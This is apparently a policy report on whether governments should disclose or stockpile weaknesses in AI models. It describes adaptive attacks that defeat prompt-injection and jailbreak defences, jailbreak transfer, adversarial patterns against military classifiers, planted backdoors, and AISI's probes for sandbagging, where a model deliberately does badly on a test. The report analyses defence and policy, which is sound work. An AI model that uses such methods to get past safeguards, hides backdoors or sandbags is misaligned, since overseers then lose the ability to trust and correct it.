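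Early attempts at retraining required a lot of extra training and only partly worked. Subtle noise patterns easily fool image classifiers, and Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to make classifiers more resistant. It required extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%. The same kinds of noise still fooled it more than half the time. Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. For example, a defence against images altered to hide a tank may make it easier to alter a picture of an empty field so that the classifier detects a tank.

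A developer may also decide retraining isn't worth the money. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, then its best-known model, it chose not to spend an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. Musser and colleagues expected such decisions to become common. Both reports rely mainly on research from before ChatGPT, but later work on chatbots has found similar problems.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

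Many papers on protecting chatbots report that almost every attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had usually relied on a fixed list of known attacks, or on automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

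Quite different kinds of defence failed against attacks adapted to them. Two of the defences give the model clearer instructions about which text to trust. In a standard test, as few as 1% of prompt injections succeeded against these, but more than 95% of adapted attacks did. For a model that its developers had retrained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also got past three of four filters, including a commercial one from Google, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

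In an online competition, more than 500 people collectively found successful attacks for every test in a selected subset, compared with 69% for an automated search. An agency therefore can't easily base a NOBUS judgement on its own hackers' skill, at least for models with defences like these.

The study shows that attackers can break these defences, but not that they can do so easily. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and access to each filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. Someone attacking a commercial service would seldom see that score, and the company might ban the account after a few hundred attempts. They also tested each defence mainly on its own, while large developers combine several. However, stacking more filters didn't stop the attacks Nasr and colleagues tried.

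They still recommend filters to stop unsophisticated attackers, but filters also block legitimate requests. Many of the successful prompt injections looked like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also stop a lot of harmless messages.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies distinguishes them from a trick that gets a model to produce one toxic remark. Universal jailbreaks are more useful to somebody planning serious harm, who would need accurate answers to many questions in a row.

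AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had become harder. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Its expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

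Two systems don't establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. AISI found much less progress on other subjects and at some other developers, and a few recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the developer's investment in defences seemed to matter far more.

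Seven hours is also short compared with the median of 22 days that RAND's exploit writers needed once they had a software flaw.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

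AISI had more success against GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. But AISI had extensive access that ordinary users lack, and OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported before FAR.AI ran its tests. The two results are therefore compatible, and a model that resists a cheap automated search may still be vulnerable to a well-equipped state.

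Defences that withstand human attackers for a long time can also fail suddenly. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) describes an automated attack that gets past the strongest safeguards in commercial use. Safeguards of this type had withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers.

### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so one change can protect every user at once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart, found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But CAISI had combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against a model that can act.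 Fixing the software flaws alone may have been enough to stop the attack, so OpenAI's speed doesn't show how quickly a developer can correct the model itself.

Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) state in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. This is consistent with the high failure rates that Nasr and colleagues found, because blocking one jailbreak leaves others for experts to find. Each report still helps if it makes the next jailbreak take longer to find, and AISI credits some of the recent improvement to developers who find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

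Updates can also remove a weakness by accident. Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses may be very short-lived where an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data. An agency that saved a jailbreak for a crisis might find that a routine update had disabled it, even though nobody else had discovered it. Software flaws often stay secret for years, so an agency can include them in its plans, which it can't do with a weakness in a hosted model.

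Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and AISI found that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters. Someone who wants such a model's help with a weapon doesn't need a secret jailbreak, so reporting one to the developer wouldn't stop them.

Users of an open-weight model may still need protection from other people. Suppose a hospital uses one to summarise patients' letters, and a prompt injection hidden in a letter can make the model send records to a stranger. If the hospital learns of this, it can add a filter, restrict what the model may send, or install a corrected version. If it has adapted the model to its own records, it will have to repeat that work on the corrected version, and a fix designed for the original may not suit the adapted copy. The hospital may also be slow to install the fix, as English hospitals were with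 an ordinary Windows patch before the WannaCry attack.

It may also be hard to tell which users are at risk. With ordinary software, a security team can check the version number and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the manufacturer published. Lohn and Hoffman note that these checks are less useful for models that users have tailored.

Before releasing a model, developers can try to prevent some misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training by users might undo the protection.

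### Attacks that transfer between models

Attacks on AI models often transfer, meaning that they also work on models the attacker never tested. A flaw in one company's router, by contrast, doesn't normally affect another company's router unless the two share code. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a single jailbreak that worked on both a model with 70 billion parameters and one of a different design with only 125 million. Attackers can also develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one.

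The success rate depends on the attack and the models. *SoK* (2026) compared several attack methods and found that the most transferable succeeded about 43% of the time on average. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports 21% for attacks carried from open-weight models to commercial ones, though it describes these tests as preliminary. Commercial models have extra filters, which may explain part of the difference.

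A 21% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attack independently had a 21% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.79^10, or about 91%. The real figure is probably lower, because a filter that stops one attack is likely to stop similar ones.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why some attacks transfer from one model to another and others don't. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open-weight models and collected ten answers to every prompt. Another model scored each answer from 0, for safe or irrelevant, to 1, for fully harmful and helpful. A prompt's strength was its average score over the ten answers, and it counted as a success if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

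They also measured how similarly two models process text. They fed each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar activity. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt pairings that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one model's lists. If the two models' lists share 50 entries for every prompt, the similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or one third.

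For highly similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so an agency can't assume that an attack on a very different foreign model won't work on domestic ones.

Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate others, using only the other models' answers to harmless questions. After this training, jailbreaks developed on the imitations worked better against the originals. The experiments used open-weight models, but attackers can imitate a hosted model in the same way. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives less protection than it seems to, unless the developer notices the attacker's questions.

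Transfer weakens a NOBUS judgement, because a rival can find an attack without studying the target. It also means that a weakness kept secret in a foreign model may exist in domestic ones. An agency that finds a jailbreak for a Chinese open-weight model can easily check this by trying it on American models before deciding whether to keep it secret. If the jailbreak works on them, the case for telling their developers is much stronger, whatever the agency decides about the Chinese model.

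Defenders may also be able to use transfer. If jailbreaks aimed at a large model usually work on a small one, a developer could send each request to the small model first and block any request that produces a harmful answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* investigates this idea.

### What is known about rediscovery

None of these studies measures how often two people independently find the same AI model weakness, so there is no yearly rate to put into the decision rule. The rates for software are of little use in estimating the rate for chatbots. Developers could probably estimate it by counting duplicates among the jailbreaks that outsiders report to them, as Herr and colleagues did with browser bugs.

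To estimate whether others will find a weakness, reviewers would first have to decide what counts as the same weakness. Two people who find the same flaw in a router have found the same few lines of code, but two people who jailbreak a chatbot may have used texts with nothing in common, and nobody can point to a shared mistake. Rediscovery may be rare if only identical wording counts, but it is close to certain for a weakly defended model if any reliable way past the safeguards counts. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models it tested, and some of them used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

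The broader definition matters more for defence, because any working jailbreak puts users at risk. The narrower one matters to an agency that wants to know how long its own jailbreak will last. For software, the two definitions usually lead to similar conclusions, but a jailbreak can remain secret for years while hundreds of other people get the same results with different jailbreaks.

If another jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $58 to find, an agency gains almost nothing by hoarding the one it has. Reporting it also achieves little, because an attacker can find another for the same price. For the best-defended models, the cost is above $14,000, which is still far below the $5 million to $15 million a year that RAND's figures imply for a software weapon. FAR.AI's estimates exclude the cost of developing its tools, and they cover getting harmful answers from a model, not attacks such as taking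 over a foreign ministry's AI assistant. A way to take over such an assistant could be worth much more if it were hard to replace.

A new method that defeats many well-defended models is closer to a software zero-day. It takes rare expertise to develop, and disclosing it could help developers strengthen defences against a whole class of attacks. A review board could reasonably examine such methods, though it would soon be overwhelmed if it examined every jailbreak.

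### Interpretability findings

Finding a weakness through interpretability requires the model's parameters, so only the developer, those it has given access, and anyone who has stolen the parameters can look for one in a closed model. An agency that has been given access or has stolen the parameters might have a good NOBUS claim with respect to other governments. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can study an open-weight model, so the agency could lose its advantage as soon as a university laboratory studied the same model.

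A finding may also apply to only one version of a model. Retraining changes the parameters, so the pattern of activity that controls refusals in this year's version may work differently in the next. AISI had a related problem when it tried to identify sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. It used probes, which are classifiers that detect signs of a particular behaviour in a model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models, even when the tasks were hard, but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. Since AISI changed both the model and the task, it is unclear which caused the decline. A finding might still apply to similar models, as jailbreaks do, but an agency would have to test this each time.

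The same finding can often help both defenders and attackers. A developer that knows which internal activity accompanies a model's refusals can monitor it for signs of an attack, while someone with a copy of the parameters can suppress it. For a closed model, telling the developer mostly helps defence, because outsiders can't reach the internal activity. Publishing a finding about an open-weight model gives everyone the means to attack copies that nobody can recall. The extra harm may be small if the finding concerns refusals, which users can already remove easily. It could be larger if the finding shows how to make a model behave badly without its owner noticing.

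### How the weaknesses compare with software flaws

The table compares software zero-days with the main kinds of AI model weakness. The software rediscovery rates come from the 2017 studies, while the other entries in the last column are rough judgements based on search times and who has access to the model.

| Weakness | Does a fix exist? | Cost in performance | Does the fix reach every copy? | How soon do others find it? |
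|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software zero-day | Usually, and it is often complete | Usually small | Only if users install it | About 6% to 22% a year before recent AI models, probably faster now |
| Adversarial example | Partial | Can be large, such as accuracy falling from 79% to 62% | Not if users have tailored their copies | Quickly for public models, more slowly for secret ones |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Usually for the reported jailbreak, but not for all jailbreaks | Filters block some harmless requests | Yes, sometimes within a day | Minutes to hours for experts on many models, longer on the best defended |
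| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | No lasting fix | Leaving out training data may remove useful knowledge | No | At once, since users can remove refusals themselves |
| Prompt injection | Partial | Filters block some harmless text | Yes if hosted, otherwise only if operators act | Probably quickly, given how many defences have failed |
| Planted backdoor | Uncertain, since defenders must first detect it | Unknown | Yes if hosted, otherwise only if operators act | Possibly never without the trigger |
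| Interpretability finding | Depends on the finding | Unknown | Yes if hosted, otherwise only if operators act | Slowly for closed models, sooner for open-weight ones |

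## Military research on deceiving an adversary's AI systems

Counter-AI refers to military methods of deceiving, degrading or disabling an opponent's AI systems. These include hiding a tank from an image classifier, slipping false data into a model's training set and breaking into the computer that runs the model. Armies don't let outsiders query the models that guide their drones, so weaknesses in these models are harder to find than jailbreaks for a public chatbot, which anyone can test. An agency that finds such a weakness may therefore have it to itself for longer.

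### From a stand-in model to a moving target

To fool an opponent's classifier with an adversarial example, an army has to go through roughly four stages: learn what it can about the model, build a stand-in, find an input that fools the stand-in, and make that input work outdoors against the real model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study of the danger these attacks pose to American military systems, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tried parts of this sequence and had the most trouble with the last stage.

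For the early stages of their work, researchers trained a small image classifier that labelled 73% of test pictures correctly, then attacked it with varying amounts of inside knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
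| Neither | 18% |

Knowing nothing about the model hindered the attacker surprisingly little, because attacks often transfer between models. But the test favored the attacker, who could alter every pixel of the picture. The stand-in may also have been unusually close to the target, because both were trained on pictures from the same very uniform public collection. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the attack became slightly weaker. An opponent's own surveillance photographs would probably differ by much more than a blur. The attacker also can't normally test an attack on the real system unless it has captured one, so it may not learn that the stand-in was poor until the attack fails.

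For the last stage, the researchers drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had printed coloured patterns designed to confuse three detection models they knew everything about. When they added the patterns to images digitally, the models detected almost nothing. In the desert, the patterns worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet, they caused one model to detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but much above that the camera could no longer make out the patterns and they had no effect. To fool a surveillance aircraft at a realistic distance, an army might have to paint a pattern the size of a football field, which would be too large for a moving vehicle.

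Video makes hiding harder still. If a pattern fools the model in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the model identifies the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, which favours the defender. Consecutive frames look much alike, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next.

The altitude result is also less reassuring for operators of small attack drones than for operators of surveillance aircraft, because a drone that flies into its target passes through the last hundred feet, where the patterns did have an effect. By then, though, it may be too late to evade the drone.

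Defenders can combine sensors, since a pattern that causes errors in a camera system does not affect radar. This works only if the software combines the sensors' data sensibly. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that did not involve an attack, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but its software discarded an object's movement history each time it reclassified the object. It did so at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and so failed to predict that the woman would cross the car's path.

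### Camouflage, static and jamming

The value of counter-AI research depends partly on how it compares with older, cheaper methods of deception. For example, an army can cover a tank with a net without building a stand-in for the adversary's model.

In speech recognition, older techniques worked better than an adversarial attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that identified Mandarin speakers in 82% of clips on average. The adversarial attack, which adds calculated noise that listeners can't hear, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. But it also requires full knowledge of the target model, and it stopped working when the audio was played aloud and sent by radio. A newer attack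 worked over the air 70% to 100% of the time in other researchers' laboratory tests, and Zhang and colleagues thought attacks on speech systems might be close to military use.

The results differed for radar. The researchers simulated small metal reflectors, which produce bright spots in radar images, on top of military vehicles. This lowered a detection model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the model on images that included reflectors brought it back to 56. The bright spots would also have revealed the vehicles' locations to a human analyst.

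Zhang and colleagues studied only ways of hiding things and left decoys for later work. In Ukraine, both armies have commonly used wooden and inflatable copies of weapons to draw fire. A good decoy can deceive both a human pilot and an algorithm, so its maker does not need to know anything about the enemy's software. Russian crews have also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, which would mean that tyres can serve much the same purpose as a calculated pattern.

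Jamming has so far been a more important defence against drones than any of these, because it cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. It also gives armies a reason to put AI on the drone, so that it can finish its attack without the link. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to potential contractors, includes pictures from Ukraine of a drone that identifies a target and strikes it autonomously, and of gun turrets that aim themselves. The more successful jamming is, the more drones will depend on AI models, which an opponent would have to deceive instead.

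A third option is to break into the computers around the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that this is often more practical than a mathematical attack for someone who already has access, and that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) likewise calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. An agency that does this exploits ordinary software flaws, which the VEP already covers.

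### Programmes that describe themselves as defensive

The American research programmes with the most published results have aimed to protect AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences worked only against specific attacks known in advance, and that it wanted new ones that would work against a wider range of attacks.

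GARD's researchers came from universities, IBM, Google and other organisations, and they made much of their work public. According to DARPA's *GARD*, this work includes a testbed for trying defences against known attacks, a toolbox for evaluating models, and a collection of images for studying how printed patterns perform in the real world. MeriTalk reported that the programme's manager justified this openness by saying that cryptography had improved because specialists let others try to break it. The Pentagon's central AI office also received some of the defences. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) noted that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. The later results on chatbots and battlefield systems suggest that GARD improved the testing of defences more than it solved the underlying problem.

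IARPA, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in trained models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which an enemy might train to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Work began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al.) reported the results in January 2026. Two detection methods had emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is fast but works badly on large models. The other tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour, which takes much more computing power but did better as models grew. Neither gives much protection to today's largest language models, and nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming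 the model.

TrojAI researchers also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model whose training pictures of cows all had grass in the background may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and found that attackers can potentially exploit them just like planted ones. These weaknesses are attractive to a state studying a rival's model because they require no access to the rival's training. But if two armies train on similar public pictures, their models might learn the same shortcut, which would leave the finder's own side exposed too.

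The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI from theft and tampering, and in 2024 it published advice with allied agencies on deploying AI systems securely. The center's stated task is defensive, but a weakness its staff find in a widely used model could also interest the NSA's hackers.

### SABER and the line between testing and attack

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is harder to classify. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes its purpose as ensuring that American troops can trust their own AI. A team of specialists will attack the military's existing vehicles and drones in realistic conditions, because earlier demonstrations took place mostly in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

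DARPA was blunter in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for companies considering a bid. SABER is meant to assess vulnerabilities but "is not interested in defense". Its scope excludes making the tested systems more robust, although the attackers will share what they learn with the systems' operators. When one company asked about attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that this was "certainly within scope". The programme tests American systems, but it will also leave the government with a collection of attacks that have worked in the field. The intended recipients of the results include the Pentagon's testing office and Cyber Command, whose job includes using such attacks.

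Bastian, who manages SABER, planned two nine-month exercises. In the first, attackers try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second they try to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. They may interfere at any point, from the scenery a model learns from to the sensors, the stored data and the model itself. Their knowledge of the target will range from complete access to almost none. The exercises exclude language models because the vehicles rely on small models that interpret sensor data.

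A formula measures the attacking team's effectiveness, R:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 10, so that P is 0.5. If T is 0.6 and C is 0.4, the denominator is 0.5 and R is 2. An attack that slows the vehicle to 4 kilometres an hour for the same time and money reduces P to 0.2 and raises R to 2.5, a 25% improvement. The team aims for a 40% improvement by the last experiment of each exercise. Because time and cost count, a crude attack prepared in an afternoon may score as well as a sophisticated one that takes months. That seems right for a tool that soldiers would have to adapt in a hurry.

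Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million in May. Outsiders may hear little of what these teams discover, because SABER operates at the Secret level and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. GARD's researchers, by contrast, had put their tools online for anyone to use.

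### Chinese writing on counter-AI

Chinese military writers expect future wars to be "intelligentised", with AI speeding up decisions and controlling weapons. Some reason that an army that depends on AI gives its opponent new targets. Articles in the Chinese military press group these targets into data, algorithms and computing power. An attacker could feed a model misleading data, exploit the way it classifies its inputs, or disable the hardware it runs on. These targets are largely the same as the points of attack in Bastian's presentation.

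Essays of this kind are weak evidence of working attacks, since an officer can write one without having seen an American model. But they matter for a NOBUS judgement. An American agency that discovers a general way to fool image classifiers can't rule out that its Chinese counterparts are looking for the same thing. Zhang and colleagues point out that, unlike hacking techniques, most new attacks of this type are published in academic papers, which Chinese researchers both read and write.

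### Whether a deception keeps

An agency with an effective pattern for confusing an enemy's drones might want to save it for a war, but the enemy will keep changing its model. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy retrains its model every six months and the pattern has a 70% chance of surviving each round. After two years, the chance that it still works is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Software exploits often last for years, and an agency can usually check whether one still works by buying the latest version of the product. It can't buy a Chinese targeting model, so the only sure test is to try the pattern on the enemy's actual system, which risks revealing it.

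Using the pattern in a real operation carries the same risk. Zhang and colleagues write that once a defender notices an attack, updating the model against that example is often trivial, and the new software can reach the field within hours. They conclude that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. Some attacks are harder to discover than others. A decoy that draws a missile leaves wreckage, but a pattern that hides a missile launcher leaves a photograph in which nothing seems wrong. An enemy that relies on the model because it has too few analysts might not notice for months.

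Armies have faced this problem before in electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar. The American military has "wartime reserve modes", ways of operating its radars, radios and jammers that it avoids using in peacetime so that nobody can record the signals and prepare for them. Militaries have also held back countermeasures. By 1942 the British knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would swamp German radar with false echoes, but they did not use the foil until the raid on Hamburg in July 1943, largely because they feared that Germany would copy it. German engineers had already invented the same thing, and their superiors were keeping it secret for the same reason.

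The foil worked very well over Hamburg, but the Germans began adapting within weeks, first with new tactics and later with a radar that the strips affected less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the winner of such a contest is the side that is quicker to realise an enemy has defeated its equipment, withdraw it and field a replacement. On that view, a stock of ready-made tricks is worth less than the ability to produce new ones quickly.

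The precedent also fits some AI weaknesses better than others. A reserve mode is built into an army's own equipment, so the army can use it for as long as it keeps that equipment. The foil used against German radar worked because metal reflects radio waves, which German engineers could work around but not change. A printed pattern that fools an AI model usually exploits that one model's parameters, which its owner can replace overnight. An agency could more sensibly keep in reserve a method for using a captured drone to develop a working deception within days, or a shortcut that many models learn from similar training data. DARPA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it asked SABER's bidders for attacks that work against a variety of systems.

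Such general methods are also the most likely to work against the finder's own side. An agency can protect its own forces by secretly warning their operators, as SABER's attackers will do after each exercise. But a civilian carmaker whose vehicles interpret the road in a similar way would not get that warning.

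## Backdoors placed by states, from Dual_EC_DRBG to AI models

Most weaknesses that armies look for in a rival's AI models arise by accident during training. A state can also create one deliberately by planting a backdoor in a product before customers get it. The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA wrote and NIST, the American standards institute, approved in 2006. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a key that makes its output predictable.

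The VEP is poorly suited to flaws that the government plants. The U.S. Government charter defends keeping some flaws secret partly on the grounds that the government "has not created these vulnerabilities", which is untrue of a backdoor that an agency planted. The charter defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a backdoor, but agencies have to submit only flaws that are "newly discovered", and an agency could argue that it did not discover a flaw it built. If the manufacturer helped to plant the backdoor, its knowledge would also make the flaw "publicly known" and therefore exempt. The board considers only flaws that already exist, and nothing in the charter's public text requires an agency to justify a backdoor before planting it.

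### How the backdoor works

Encryption software needs random numbers, for example to choose the key that protects a customer's connection to a bank. It gets them from a generator, which keeps a hidden number called its state. For each random number, the generator calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later outputs, including the keys, so a good generator must make it practically impossible to work out the state from an output.

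Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object that much modern encryption relies on. It uses Q to calculate the output and P to calculate the next state. An attacker who knows the number d for which P = dQ can turn a single output into the generator's next state.

A simplified version replaces the curve with powers modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose the designer sets Q = 5 and chooses d = 6. Dividing 5⁶ = 15,625 by 23 leaves a remainder of 8, so P = 8. The designer publishes Q and P but keeps d secret.

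If the hidden state is 3, the output is 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and the next state is 8³ = 512, which leaves 6. An eavesdropper who sees the 10 and knows d calculates 10⁶ = 1,000,000, which also leaves 6. The eavesdropper now has the generator's state and can predict that the next output will be 8. The trick works in every round:

| Hidden state s | Output 5ˢ | Next state 8ˢ | Eavesdropper's result (output⁶) |
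|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 13 | 21 | 18 | 18 |

The last two columns always match because (Qˢ)ᵈ = (Qᵈ)ˢ = Pˢ. With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trying every exponent up to 22. The real curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and no publicly known method can find d from P and Q. But a designer who picks d first can easily calculate a matching P and Q.

The real generator withholds 16 bits of each result, but this gives little protection because an attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. Shumow and Ferguson reported in a 2007 conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment they ran. They did not know the official d, so they used a Q of their own. Researchers later did the same with commercial software for secure web connections. With 16 processors, they needed under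 three seconds to break one product from the security company RSA, about an hour for another, and about three hours for Microsoft's in the hardest case.

This comes close to an ideal "nobody but us" (NOBUS) capability. Two Certicom employees had worked out the same attack by January 2005, but neither they nor Shumow and Ferguson could use it against the official constants without d. By contrast, anyone who rediscovers an ordinary software flaw can usually exploit it.

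### From draft standard to withdrawal

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, was one of the standard's two named authors. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone holding that private key could calculate d. A different way of choosing Q would have made this much harder, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the exchange. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why it mattered.

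NIST approved the standard in June 2006 and revised the algorithm in March 2007. The revision's official purpose was to protect earlier random numbers if an attacker stole the generator's state. It also repaired the backdoor, which had often failed when software mixed extra data into the generator. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected those earlier numbers fully.

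Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft gave their talk that August. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, since they did not know how Q had been chosen. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider audience in November. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Users could generate their own points, but a product that did so could not get the federal certification that many vendors wanted.

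In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the algorithm and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014. By that time dozens of commercial encryption libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG, and RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE library. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), a Reuters report, cited two sources who said that RSA had received $10 million to do this. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. RSA denied entering any contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products", in a statement quoted in ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014). This denial concerns RSA's motive and leaves open whether the company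 took the money. Several current and former employees told Menn that officials had misled the company by presenting the algorithm as an advance in security.

The NSA has never publicly admitted to holding d. Richard George, a former technical director of its Information Assurance Directorate, said in 2014 that he had asked for the algorithm to be in the standard so that the agency could use it, and that he had expected nobody else to want something so slow and ugly. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. George came from the NSA's defensive side, which ran the VEP's secretariat at first. An agency's defenders may not oppose a backdoor if they believe only their own colleagues can open it.

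Under the current charter's definitions, the flaw would probably have counted as publicly known from August 2007, since anyone could read the slides. The NSA would not have had to submit it for review, even though the fact that mattered most, whether the agency held d, was still secret.

### Juniper and the replaced constant

Juniper Networks makes equipment that companies and government agencies use to encrypt traffic between their offices. In October 2008 it added Dual_EC_DRBG, with its own Q, to the software of its NetScreen devices. Juniper later said the devices were safe because they passed Dual_EC_DRBG's output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that, because of a programming error, the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The 2008 release had also lengthened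 a random number that the devices send unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave eavesdroppers enough output to recover Dual_EC_DRBG's state and decrypt some of the traffic if they knew the d for Juniper's Q. Juniper has not explained how it generated Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew d.

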